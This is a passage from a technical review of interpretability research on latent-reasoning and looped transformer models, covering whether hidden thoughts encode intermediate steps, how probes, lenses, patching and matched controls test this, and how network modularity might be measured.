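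On both logic sets, the latent models almost always gave the same answer when run with no thoughts. A second test replaced each thought with the average thought at its position, which erases anything specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic sets changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it fell by between 5.8 points (Coconut on Llama) and 31.5 points (CODI on GPT-2).

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models search through the puzzle thought by thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that a search might happen while the model reads the question, or when nobody interrupts it. They also suggest that, in the original evidence, the model may have chosen its answer at the start. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut's first thought puts most of its probability on one category and that the second concentrates it further, which could look like a search narrowing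 down, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe identified that category as the model's final answer.

A model can solve every PrOntoQA puzzle by counting mentions instead of searching. At every fork, the correct branch has more onward links, and the question also mentions it more often.

#### Where the higher scores came from

Even if the thoughts do nothing on ProsQA, differences in training may explain why Coconut did so well there. On GPT-2 it scored 98.0 per cent, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0. Coconut was also trained on written solutions, unlike the direct model, and went through its training data 50 times, compared with 25 for the direct model.

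Dilgren and Wiegreffe separated the effect of training from that of latent thoughts by training models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts, depending on a marker after the question. All three modes therefore shared the same training data. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 94.2 per cent both with and without latent thoughts, so the advantage had come from the training.

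The arithmetic result from these models is harder to interpret. The same kind of Coconut model scored 22.1 per cent with thoughts and 22.4 per cent when answering directly, while an ordinary Coconut model scored 33.1 per cent. Learning three modes at once seems to have weakened the latent mode, so the similar first two scores may not mean that thoughts are also useless for arithmetic.

### Searching for the written solution

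Since the thoughts matter only on arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning only there. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. These are the numbers that stood out for the puzzle question, with Coconut on GPT-2:

| Position | Numbers near the top of the readout | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (second), 10 (third) | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
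| 2 | 30 (first) | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | None in the top three | |
| 4 | 5 (second), 8 (third) | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 (first) | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 (second) | Input to 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 (first) | Result of 30 + 40 |

Few readouts are this tidy, so the researchers automated the check with a backtracking search. It starts from the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. From 40 it looks further back for 5 and 8, and from 30 for 3 and 10. The search succeeds if it finds every number in the solution and each input comes before its result. It ignores operators such as "+", which rarely appear in the readouts.

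For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the standard solution in 54 per cent of correctly answered questions. This rose to 65 per cent when the researchers accepted other valid solutions, and to 93 per cent when they also let the search take inputs from the question. The other three models reached 65 to 71 per cent when the search could use inputs from the question, but only 8 to 17 per cent when it couldn't, because their thoughts mostly contain results, not the numbers used to compute them.

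As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even when they tried five such solutions per question, the search found one only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so ten tokens per position are too few to match just any calculation. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because a solution to another problem uses different numbers and usually ends in a different answer. Wrong calculations built from the question's own numbers would have been a harder test.

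The search also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of the questions the model answered wrongly. One of these asks how much money Bailey started with if she has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks. The readouts contained the correct last step, 100 − 40 = 60, but ranked 140 higher, and the model answered 140.

Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step ones. Some failures come from the method rather than the model. On one question, Coconut on GPT-2 seems to have added three numbers in one step where the standard solution used two. On another, it may have represented 30 per cent as "30".

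### Changing a number in the question

Backtracking requires a known solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed forward chaining, which proposes a solution from the readouts and tests it. For each thought, it takes the highest-ranked whole number as a result and lists the calculations that could have produced it. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether the readout changes as it should if the calculation is right.

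In one question, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have "10 times less" than the total awarded. A thought in CODI on Llama decoded to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the first calculation would give 16 and the second 18, and the readout became 16. When they changed the 10 to a 20, the second calculation would give 7, but the readout stayed at 17. The calculation 22 − 5 passed all three of its tests, and 5 + 22 − 10 passed one.

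The researchers counted a full solution as verified if every step passed a minimum number of its three tests. They used 460 questions whose numbers were all different and each a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they used forward chaining and verified a solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, 84 per cent when it had to pass two, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. The 84 and 67 per cent figures deserve more weight, because 5 + 22 − 10 would have met the one-test standard. Wrong answers had verified solutions much less often, by up to 62 percentage points.

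Coconut's rate was as much as 49 points lower with Llama as the base model than with GPT-2, while CODI's differed by no more than 8 points. Of all the models, Coconut on Llama also lost the least arithmetic performance when average thoughts replaced its own, so its rate may be lower because it did less of its computation in the thoughts.

Forward chaining is better evidence than a static readout because it shows that a thought tracks a particular quantity, but it doesn't show that anything later depends on the thought. Changing a number in the question affects every position that attends to the question, including those that produce the answer. The readout and the answer could therefore both change correctly even if the model never used the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the solutions they recovered as plausible hypotheses and don't claim that the model uses them.

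### The same patterns in models without feedback

Aswal and colleagues tested the reported patterns with matched controls, which are models trained in the same way but without the mechanism under study. The most important was a "pause" model. It has the same format, training stages and number of thought positions as Coconut, but the input at each thought position is a learned vector that doesn't depend on the previous hidden state. If feeding hidden states back as input produces the search pattern, the pause model should not show it.

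A second comparison model kept the feedback but did not train on the stages strictly in order. At each step, it had a 0.3 probability of training on a stage other than the current one. The researchers also examined plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing, forcing both to process thought positions that they had never learned to use.

To look for the search pattern, they used ProsQA. After k thoughts, they made the model continue in words and measured the probability of each category k steps from the start. A search should begin with the probability spread over several categories and then concentrate it on the right ones. In the table, a spread of 1 means all the candidates are equally likely, and 0 means one has all the probability.

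| Model (GPT-2) | Spread after 1 thought | Spread after 4 | Top candidate correct after 1 | Top candidate correct after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.47 | 0.14 | 65.1% | 92.9% |
| Pause model, no feedback | 0.51 | 0.13 | 64.9% | 97.3% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The pause model showed the pattern at least as clearly as Coconut. The mixed-stage model, which feeds its thoughts back, became less accurate with depth. So the pattern seems to depend more on the order of training than on the feedback.

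The scratchpad pattern was no more specific. On arithmetic with GPT-2, CODI's thoughts showed an intermediate result from the written solution 41.5 per cent of the time, and the pause model's did so 62.1 per cent of the time. Yet the pause model answered only 26.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for CODI. On Llama, CODI showed an intermediate result 30.2 per cent of the time, and the base model, which had no training on the task, 30.7 per cent. Of the Llama models with thoughts, the mixed-stage model answered the most questions correctly, at 51.7 per cent, but showed intermediate results least often, at 9.0 per cent.

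These comparisons undermine the claim that feedback or CODI's training method is responsible for the patterns, but they don't show that the patterns are meaningless. The pause model may calculate 30 at one of its thought positions and use it later, since each position runs through every layer and can attend to the earlier ones. Aswal and colleagues used interventions to examine the separate question of whether a model uses what can be decoded from its states.

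### Removing the thoughts

The first intervention removed all the thoughts when the model was in use. These are the GPT-2 results:

| Model | Graph puzzles (ProsQA) | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic (GSM8k) | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

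The Coconut and CODI rows match the results of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who trained their own models. The thoughts matter a lot for arithmetic but hardly at all for the graph puzzles. On Llama, removing the thoughts made no difference to any model on the puzzles, but it lowered Coconut's arithmetic score from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent.

Coconut's drop in accuracy to 7.7 per cent on GPT-2 when its thoughts are removed probably exaggerates how much they contribute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 model trained to answer directly scored 16.8 per cent on the same kind of problem. Some of Coconut's drop may occur because the end of its training included no problems without thoughts.

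The mixed-stage model improved by more than eight points without its thoughts. Its training kept returning to earlier stages, in which it wrote out its steps, so with no thoughts to continue from, it may have gone back to reasoning in words. It scored 39.1 per cent, close to the 41.9 per cent of the GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning.

### Patching thoughts from one question into another

A model that can answer without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, because it can have another way to reach the answer when they are removed. To test this, Aswal and colleagues patched states from a run on one question into a run on another question with a different answer, and measured the effect with their recovery score (1 for full recovery, 0 for none).

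On the graph puzzles, copying the states at all the question's positions restored most of the original output. For Coconut on GPT-2, this recovered about 90 per cent, based on the divergences in the paper's appendix, while copying all the thoughts recovered about 7 per cent.

On arithmetic, copying all of Coconut's thoughts had more effect than copying all the question's positions, recovering about 69 per cent compared with 52. Single thoughts recovered between 7 and 40 per cent, so no one thought contained the whole calculation. Aswal and colleagues describe CODI in similar terms, but in their appendix the question's positions recovered more than CODI's thoughts, about 60 per cent compared with 48.

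The Llama results were less clear. Aswal and colleagues found that copying all of Coconut's thoughts did little to restore its arithmetic answers, even though removing them had cut accuracy by almost two thirds. This could happen if the later layers need to combine the thoughts with the right question.

### Where the influence sits

If a thought affects the answer, the effect may come from only part of the vector. Aswal and colleagues looked for that part using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number of the thought would change the error in the answer. They collected the gradients for many questions and kept the few directions that accounted for 95 per cent of their total strength. This splits each thought in two:

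h = h_B + h_rest

Here h_B is the part of the thought along the sensitive directions. The researchers then rescaled it:

h′ = α · h_B + h_rest

Setting α to 0 removes the sensitive part, an α of 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and an α of 10 makes the sensitive part ten times as strong. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

A GPT-2 thought has 768 numbers. For Coconut, about 12 directions were enough on the graph puzzles and about 127 on arithmetic. Removing those 127 cut Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 per cent, while removing random directions left it at 34.6. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8 to 35.7 per cent, and removing random directions barely changed it. Most of what Coconut's arithmetic thoughts contribute therefore lies in about a sixth of their dimensions.

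The mixed-stage model's arithmetic accuracy rose to 39.1 per cent when the researchers removed the thoughts entirely, but fell to 9.9 per cent when they removed only the sensitive directions from them. The later stages must therefore have been responding to the thoughts, even though the model did better without them.

On the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive directions changed nothing, but amplifying them enough did change answers. At 50 times normal strength, 17.2 per cent of Coconut's answers flipped, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions. At 100 times, the figures were 34.4 and 1.2 per cent. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is graded rather than all-or-nothing. The mixed-stage result supports this better than the amplification does, because a thought whose sensitive part is 50 times too strong is unlike anything the model would produce by itself.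 The flips show that later layers can respond to those directions, but not that they do so in normal use. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones, and sometimes more.

Aswal and colleagues also asked whether influential thoughts develop differently from one step to the next, and they acknowledge that the pattern they found on GPT-2 doesn't carry over to Llama. They compared the sensitive directions of neighbouring thoughts on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For Coconut on GPT-2, the similarity was 0.97 on the graph puzzles, where thoughts have little influence, and 0.51 on arithmetic, where they have a lot. This suggested that thoughts with little influence barely change between steps. On Llama the order was reversed, with 0.86 on the graph puzzles and 0.93 on arithmetic.

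### Reconciling the two studies

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent reasoning models mostly encode interpretable processes, while Aswal and colleagues conclude that thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The experiments conflict less than the conclusions because the two teams used different comparisons. One comparison found that solutions to other problems rarely appear in a thought, so the readouts reflect the question at hand. The other found similar readouts in models without feedback, so the readouts can't be used to determine what feedback contributes.

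Researchers still disagree about thoughts that a model can do without. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that thoughts on the logic sets contain no useful information for the answer, and they advise against interpreting thoughts before showing that they are necessary. Aswal and colleagues object that removing thoughts can trigger a different way of solving the problem. Their mixed-stage model on arithmetic shows why this matters. For ordinary Coconut on the graph puzzles, however, the results of removing, averaging and patching the thoughts all suggest that they have very little influence.

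Neither study changed one decoded value inside a thought to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The closest evidence comes from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a December 2025 post by Cywiński and colleagues about CODI on Llama. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, they found that the third and fifth thoughts store the first two intermediate results of three-step problems, then used activation patching to confirm that the model needs these results. This is the best support so far for the scratchpad interpretation, though it covers one model and one type of problem. Cywiński and colleagues also trained a model with three modes, which scored 41.6 per cent with thoughts and 36.7 per cent answering directly. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version of the same experiment, thoughts lowered the score by 2.4 points. The contents of a thought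 can evidently affect an answer even when thoughts bring little overall benefit.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found that CODI's thoughts contained the intermediate values of calculations with fewer than three steps but lacked the middle values of longer ones. The model performed the last step at the answer position, not in a thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also summarize this paper.

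The search interpretation may hold for models trained on latent reasoning from scratch. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared such models with models that had first learned ordinary language, and found that only those trained from scratch carried out a parallel search on ProsQA. This fits an earlier theoretical paper, which supported its account of the search with a two-layer model trained from scratch. It is unknown whether larger models trained this way would also search.

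Most of these models are tiny by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the causal tests to Coconut and CODI models with 4 billion parameters. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, it found that some thoughts have more influence than others and that their effects can extend beyond neighbouring steps.

### An order for the tests

A claim such as "the model stores 30 in its second thought and adds 40 to it later" should be tested in three ways, starting with the one that takes the least work.

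To test whether a model needs its thoughts, researchers can remove them, or replace them with average ones, and check whether the answers get worse. On ProsQA, this test would have cast doubt on the search interpretation before anyone analysed a readout. If accuracy doesn't fall, researchers can't say that the model needs its thoughts, although it may still use them when they are present. If accuracy falls, they should check whether the unfamiliar format caused the drop. Using average thoughts helps with this because it keeps the number of thoughts the same.

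A matched control is a model trained without the mechanism, but on the same data, in the same order and for as long. Researchers can then check whether it shows the same pattern. If the pause model also shows 30, then feeding thoughts back did not put it there. This test requires a second training run, which is practical for GPT-2 but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

An **intervention** changes the decoded value without changing the question. In the puzzle example, a researcher could run the question with 2 crosswords, which makes the first result 20, and copy the part of the thought that encodes 20 into the original run. If the model adds that value to 40, it should answer 60. An answer of 70 would suggest that it has another source for the 30, and any other number would suggest that the edit had disrupted something else. An equally large change in a random direction should leave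 the answer at 70.

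## When a step cannot be decoded, did it fail to happen?

Researchers can edit a value only after they have decoded it. Sometimes a model answers a three-step question correctly, but no lens or probe finds the second step. The model may have skipped that step or performed it in a way these tools can't detect. Looped transformers are well suited to studying this question because every iteration uses the same weights and ends at a natural boundary where researchers can record the state.

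One iteration computes

s_i = R(s_{i-1}, h_in)

Here R is the shared block, s_i is the state after iteration i, and h_in is the input. Some models receive the input only once, while others receive it at every iteration, which is called input injection. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides a looped transformer into a read-in part, a looped body and a read-out part that produces the answer.

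### A task with known steps

To tell whether a step is missing, researchers need to know what it should have been. Sesodia and colleagues used a task in which the prompt lists the arrows of a cycle through 16 nodes in shuffled order, such as 6 → 2, 3 → 11, 2 → 9 and 11 → 6. The question gives a start node and a number of hops. From node 3, four hops lead through 11, 6 and 2 to the answer, 9. Training never scored the intermediate nodes, so the model could handle them in any way that produced the right answer.

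A node counted as decodable if a linear probe trained on the state just before the answer reached a selectivity of 50 percentage points, here measured against shuffled labels. In the model with a four-layer block and eight iterations, the nodes of an eight-hop walk became decodable in order, roughly one per iteration. A model with an eight-layer block and only four iterations made several hops per iteration. By contrast, in one run of an ordinary 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, no node beyond the start of a four-hop question was decodable in the first 25 layers. All of them, including the answer, then became decodable between layers 26 and 30.

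The researchers then copied states from a run that began at a different node of the same cycle. The four-layer model almost always gave the other run's answer, provided the copy came after the second iteration in two training runs or after the sixth in a third. But the copied state might already have contained that answer in some hidden form, which would produce the same result.

A stricter test copied the state from a run on a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the arrows in its own prompt. Of five separately trained models, the best gave this answer 19 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. The state therefore seems to contain more than the current node, or to hold that node in a form that works only with the original cycle. These models have at most about 26 million parameters, and the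 task is artificial.

### The search for steps in Huginn

Huginn is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. It has two blocks before the loop, four inside it, and a two-block coda after it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results while Huginn answered arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2". They ran the loop 16 times and told the model to answer immediately, so any working had to take place in the hidden states.

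They read each state with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which passes the state through the two coda blocks before the output layer. In one example, the top five words were as follows.

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first block in the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth block in the loop | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

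Someone who used only the logit lens would conclude that the fourth block's state had nothing to do with arithmetic, and someone who used only the coda lens would conclude the same about the first block's state. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block may need a different format because its output goes to both the next iteration and the coda.

For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn worked through 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should rise towards the top of the readout first and 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result ranked higher on average. In most examples the two results swapped ranks at around the sixth iteration, a pattern they left for later work.

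More iterations didn't help much on school word problems either. Accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with four iterations to 4.9 per cent with 32, then stopped improving. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9 per cent under the same strict marking.

Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out. Their test assumes that the two steps fall in different iterations. Each iteration runs four blocks, so Huginn might do both steps in a single iteration, much as Sesodia and colleagues' eight-layer block made several hops at a time. Lu and colleagues also chose which blocks to read partly by how well the readouts matched the final prediction, which may have favoured blocks that show the answer over blocks that show the steps before it.

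Decoding may fail to find a value for at least four reasons. The decoding method may work only at some stages, often just the last. The state may hold the value in a form that the output layer does not use. The value may be stored at another token's position. Or the model may have taken a shortcut and never computed the value.

### Readers that fit only some stages

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares Huginn with Ouro, another looped language model. It measures how much probability the logit lens gives to the token that the model goes on to produce. In Ouro, this probability was between 0.61 and 0.65 at the end of every iteration. In Huginn, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.045 from the third iteration on, then jumped to 0.47 after the coda. Even 0.02 is far above chance, so Huginn's middle states contain readable hints of the next token, but a threshold of 0.1 would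 miss them all.

The paper connects this gap to training. Huginn's training varies the number of iterations, so any iteration might be the last, but this constrains the middle states less than scoring each one directly would.

How the states move also matters. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 iterations and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. In three of them, including Huginn, the states quickly settled at a fixed point, where another iteration changes almost nothing:

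R(s*, h_in) = s*

Each layer inside the block settles at its own fixed point. The state looks stationary if we record it once per iteration, but recording it after every layer shows that it keeps moving round the same circuit. Ouro's states, however, continued to drift.

Input injection helps states settle. For example, if the state is a single number and each iteration halves it and adds 1 for the input, a starting state of 10 becomes 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5. The state approaches 2 from any starting number. Without the input term and the shrinking that comes with it, nothing pulls the state towards a particular value. Blayney and colleagues found that, in randomly initialized models, injection produced stable states with most types of normalization, but not with the type Ouro uses.

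The separate fixed points may explain why Lu and colleagues needed different lenses for different blocks. Running the loop longer would not bring the first and fourth blocks' states together, so a lens that suits one may never suit the other. Any intermediate value would also have to appear before the states settle, because once every token's state repeats, later iterations only redo the same computation.

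A tuned lens fitted to each iteration can make up for some of these differences. Massoli and colleagues tested this on models that had memorized biographies, scoring the output layer and the tuned lenses in bits relative to a uniform guess, so a negative score is worse than guessing. After one iteration, the output layer scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits across eight models, and the tuned lenses scored between −0.6 and 5.3. Both approached 9 bits by the last iteration.

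The output layer could also be confident in a wrong answer. For the models with the most biographies to memorize, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the output layer reached 50 per cent confidence. The loop ran for 1.2 or 1.3 iterations on average, and at most 4 per cent of the answers were right.

Even with tuned lenses, facts became readable only gradually, so an unsuitable output layer wasn't the whole reason for the delay. The researchers then trained matching models whose predictions were scored after every iteration, with a separate normalization step for each. These models' own readouts reached 8.9 bits after the first iteration. When a fact becomes readable can therefore depend on how the model was trained, so a late appearance doesn't mean that retrieving the fact takes many iterations.

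### Forms that the output layer ignores

The rescaling before a language model's output layer usually removes the state's overall size, so the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same prediction. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call the result a readout blind spot, because the loop can still carry the size forward:

s_{i+1} = s_i + B(norm(s_i))

Here B is the update the layers compute. It is added to the original state, not the rescaled one, so the state's size carries over to the next iteration even though the output layer can't detect it. Scoring the prediction after an iteration does almost nothing directly to control the size of the state at that point.

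Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters to predict the next token after each of four iterations. The final states grew to average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000. When the output layer used the states without rescaling them, the lengths stayed at 44 and 77.

Such growth can make later iterations nearly useless. An update of length 1 at a right angle to the state turns a state of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but a state of length 50,000 by only about a thousandth of a degree. The models with very large states could stop after one iteration with almost no loss in accuracy. A lens would decode a sensible next token after every iteration of these models, but the prediction would be nearly the same each time, and no sequence of steps would have produced it.

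Sharma and Vu tested whether the size of each token's state, which the output layer couldn't read, mattered for prediction. They reset each state to the size it had after the first iteration and left its direction unchanged. In the smaller model, this cut the final size by 60 per cent but raised the prediction error by only 0.0004.

Lam-Muir found the same blind spot in a looped model with 30 million parameters. He measured how far the state moved in each iteration, before and after the readout first ranked the right answer highest. The raw movement doubled afterwards, but when he counted only changes of direction, it fell to about 6 per cent of its earlier level. Most of the later movement was growth in the size of the state, which had almost no effect on the readout. After this check, he withdrew an earlier interpretation of the raw movement.

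Size is a single number, so it is unlikely to encode one of 16 nodes. Sesodia and colleagues provide a more relevant case because they applied two readers, probes and the output layer, to states at the same position. In the model with eight iterations, the probes found the nodes in order in all three training runs examined. The output layer followed the walk in only one run and produced only the final answer in the other two. Even in the run where it followed the walk, it gave nodes the walk had already passed at most 10 per cent of the probability, while a probe could still decode each of them for about two more iterations.

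They think this may partly explain the result on Huginn, because Lu and colleagues used the model's own output layers and trained no probes. They also mention that the training differed and that ordinary text has no single correct value at each step.

### Values at another position

In Lam-Muir's main experiment, some steps appeared never to happen. He retrained a looped model that Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues had published in 2026. The model memorizes 2,000 facts that link 200 invented entities, then answers questions that chain several facts. A three-hop question gives a starting entity and three relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end.

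Lam-Muir read the answer position through the output layer and never recovered the intermediate entities by the criterion he had set in advance. The answer itself typically ranked first in the readout after one iteration for one-hop questions and after four for ten-hop questions. It appeared abruptly, with the gap between the two highest-scoring entities changing by about 6 to 8 units in a single iteration, compared with 0.2 or less in a typical other iteration.

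Lam-Muir is the study's only author, and AI agents did much of the analysis and coding. The study covers two training runs of one small model, both from the same random seed. Lam-Muir set his criteria before collecting the data and reported several failures to meet them. He describes the model as composing its answer silently, which leaves open where the intermediate values might be.

Massoli and colleagues examined the original models and some retrained copies. They also found that the output layer rarely produced intermediate entities at the answer position, except for the last one before the answer in some models. But probes at each relation's own token in the question could decode the entity that the relation leads to. The entities became decodable in the order of the chain.

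They then tested whether the model used these entities. On ten-hop questions, they replaced the latest entity that the probes could decode with one from another question that had the same remaining relations. They changed only the part of the state that the probe used to tell entities apart, which covers 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that the new entity leads to.

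| Iterations completed before the swap | Hops decoded so far | Entity part swapped | Whole vector swapped | Random part of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

After swaps in the first four iterations, the new answer almost never appeared before the fifth, so the swap probably did not simply carry over a finished answer. In another control, the replacement came from a question that had led to the same entity through different relations, and the original answer stayed the same more than 99 per cent of the time.

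So the intermediate entities existed in the model and affected its answer, even though its output layer showed almost none of them at the answer position. The swaps were done on only one trained model, which always ran six iterations in training, but the probes also worked on a model trained with a varying number of iterations.

The probes differed from the output layer in both position and method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained smaller models of similar design and applied the output layer at each relation's token. On questions with 14 hops, the output layer gave the correct entities peak probabilities of about 0.90 to 1.00, so in those models reading the right position was enough, without a specially trained probe.

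### Shortcuts that skip the value

Liang and colleagues found that a second type of looped model, which receives the input again at every iteration, can also answer correctly when not all of its steps are readable. This model keeps its current value at the position where it will give the answer. On chains of facts, applying the output layer at that position gave the correct entity at every step, even for questions longer than any in training. On some arithmetic tasks, however, the model answered correctly even though its early values were hard to recover and the sequence became clear only near the end.

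The arithmetic task repeats

s_k = (s_{k-1} · x_k + 1) mod M

Here x_k is the multiplier for step k, and "mod M" means taking the remainder after division by M. Suppose M is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. A value of 7 becomes 71, which leaves 21. The last step then turns 21 into 106, which leaves 6. A value of 12 becomes 121, which also leaves 21, so it ends at 6 too. Every possible value ends at 6, so a model can compute the result from the last two multipliers without using anything before them.

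If M is 11, multiplying by anything other than a multiple of 11 keeps different values distinct, so this shortcut disappears. The model that handled longer questions with M = 11 had a much more complete sequence of readable values. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks that chain functions together. Values were easier to recover when every function gave different outputs for different inputs than in the harder tasks where some functions did not.

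Difficulty alone doesn't explain the missing values. The second type of model extended to longer questions for all five composite values of M tested, but for only one of the three primes. Arithmetic with composite values was therefore easier to extend, even though some of its intermediate values were harder to find.

Merging could let a model do without a value, but that doesn't prove the model did so. Liang and colleagues looked for the values with the output layer, which could have missed values that were present.

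Another shortcut besides merging is to combine steps before applying them to the starting value. For example, multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 12 and adding 5. A model that uses the combined step never needs to compute the intermediate value, even if no information is lost.

Something similar might explain one training run in Sesodia and colleagues' study. A model with a two-layer block and 16 iterations answered 99 per cent of eight-hop questions correctly, but the nodes for hops two to seven never became decodable. Different nodes on a cycle can't merge, so the model might have combined hops, encoded the nodes in a way that a linear probe can't read, or kept them at positions the probe didn't examine.

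### An experiment to separate absent from unread

The best test would work without anyone reading the missing value. Suppose two runs use M = 11. The first has a value of 4 before its last step and a final multiplier of 3, so its answer is 2. The second has a value of 7 and a final multiplier of 5, so its answer is 3. After the earlier steps, researchers could copy the second run's state into the first, leaving the first run's token for the final multiplier unchanged.

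If the answer stays at 2, the copy had no effect. If it becomes 3, the copied state may have contained a finished answer. An answer of 0 would combine the second run's value with the first run's multiplier, because 7 × 3 + 1 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. If the model gave such combined answers reliably, the copied state must have contained the intermediate value in a usable form, even if no reader had decoded it. The researchers would need to try every iteration and different groups of positions, because they wouldn't know in advance where the value was.

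Liang and colleagues did a version of this on chains of facts whose entities they could already read. They moved an early entity's state to a later position with a different next relation. The entity implied by the new combination reached an average probability of 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had originally come next. The test now needs to be applied to values that readers can't find.

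A failed test would be harder to interpret. Sesodia and colleagues' copies between different cycles rarely produced the combined answer, even in training runs where probes could decode every node. Timing can also cause a failure, because later steps may be unable to use an entity that is still present in the state. In one of Liang and colleagues' models, an entity was still decodable 96.9 per cent of the time after further iterations, but its score for producing the next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the state raised the score to 0.698.

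To test whether a model skipped a step that can't be decoded, researchers need a positive control, a second model trained to put its intermediate values at known positions. If the same probes and swaps worked on the control but failed on the original at every iteration and position, it would be much more likely that the original had skipped the step. Even then, "absent" can only mean that the model didn't compute the value in a form that later stages could use, because a powerful probe can calculate values itself.

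Changing the remaining steps would help identify the shortcut. With M = 50, the researchers could compare questions whose last multipliers are 10 and 5 with questions whose last multipliers are 3 and 7, which keep all values apart. A model that merges values should give the combined answers only for the second kind of question. A model that combines steps in advance should fail the swap test on both kinds but still answer the original questions correctly.

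## Can readable modules be found or trained in networks not built from them?

Looped transformers at least have boundaries that people chose. An ordinary network has layers, but a layer can do part of many jobs at once, and one job can be spread over many layers. To read such a network module by module, researchers must either find modules that training already produced or change the training so that modules form.

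### The argument from internal interfaces

One argument for looking is that specialised parts of a network need an interface with a consistent format to work together. Suppose one part recognises objects and another plans movements. The planning part can't respond well unless it receives what the other part found. If the same signal stood for a wall on one input and a door on the next, the planning part would often produce the wrong movement. When there are very many possible messages, it is also efficient to build them from reusable pieces, as a restaurant slip lists the dish, the number of portions and the table.

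If two parts of a network communicate through a channel, an analyst who learned the channel's format could read everything that passes through it without studying how the parts work. This should take far less work than interpreting the network feature by feature. Edits to the channel should also have fewer side effects than edits elsewhere, because its main role is to carry information between the two parts.

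All this assumes that networks contain specialised parts, that researchers can find the boundaries between them, and that the formats stay the same from input to input. The last assumption looks the weakest. Training adjusts the sending and receiving parts together and rewards only the final answer, so a signal's meaning can change with the context as long as the receiving part also has access to that context. Sesodia and colleagues may have seen this, since the states of their looped models rarely worked in a run on a different cycle. Formats also change with depth, which is why Belrose and colleagues trained a separate translator for every layer.

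### Measuring how well a network splits

To look for parts, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight that connects them, ignoring its sign. A network is clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

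n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the link strengths of every neuron in the group. The n-cut is low when little of each group's link strength goes to neurons outside it.

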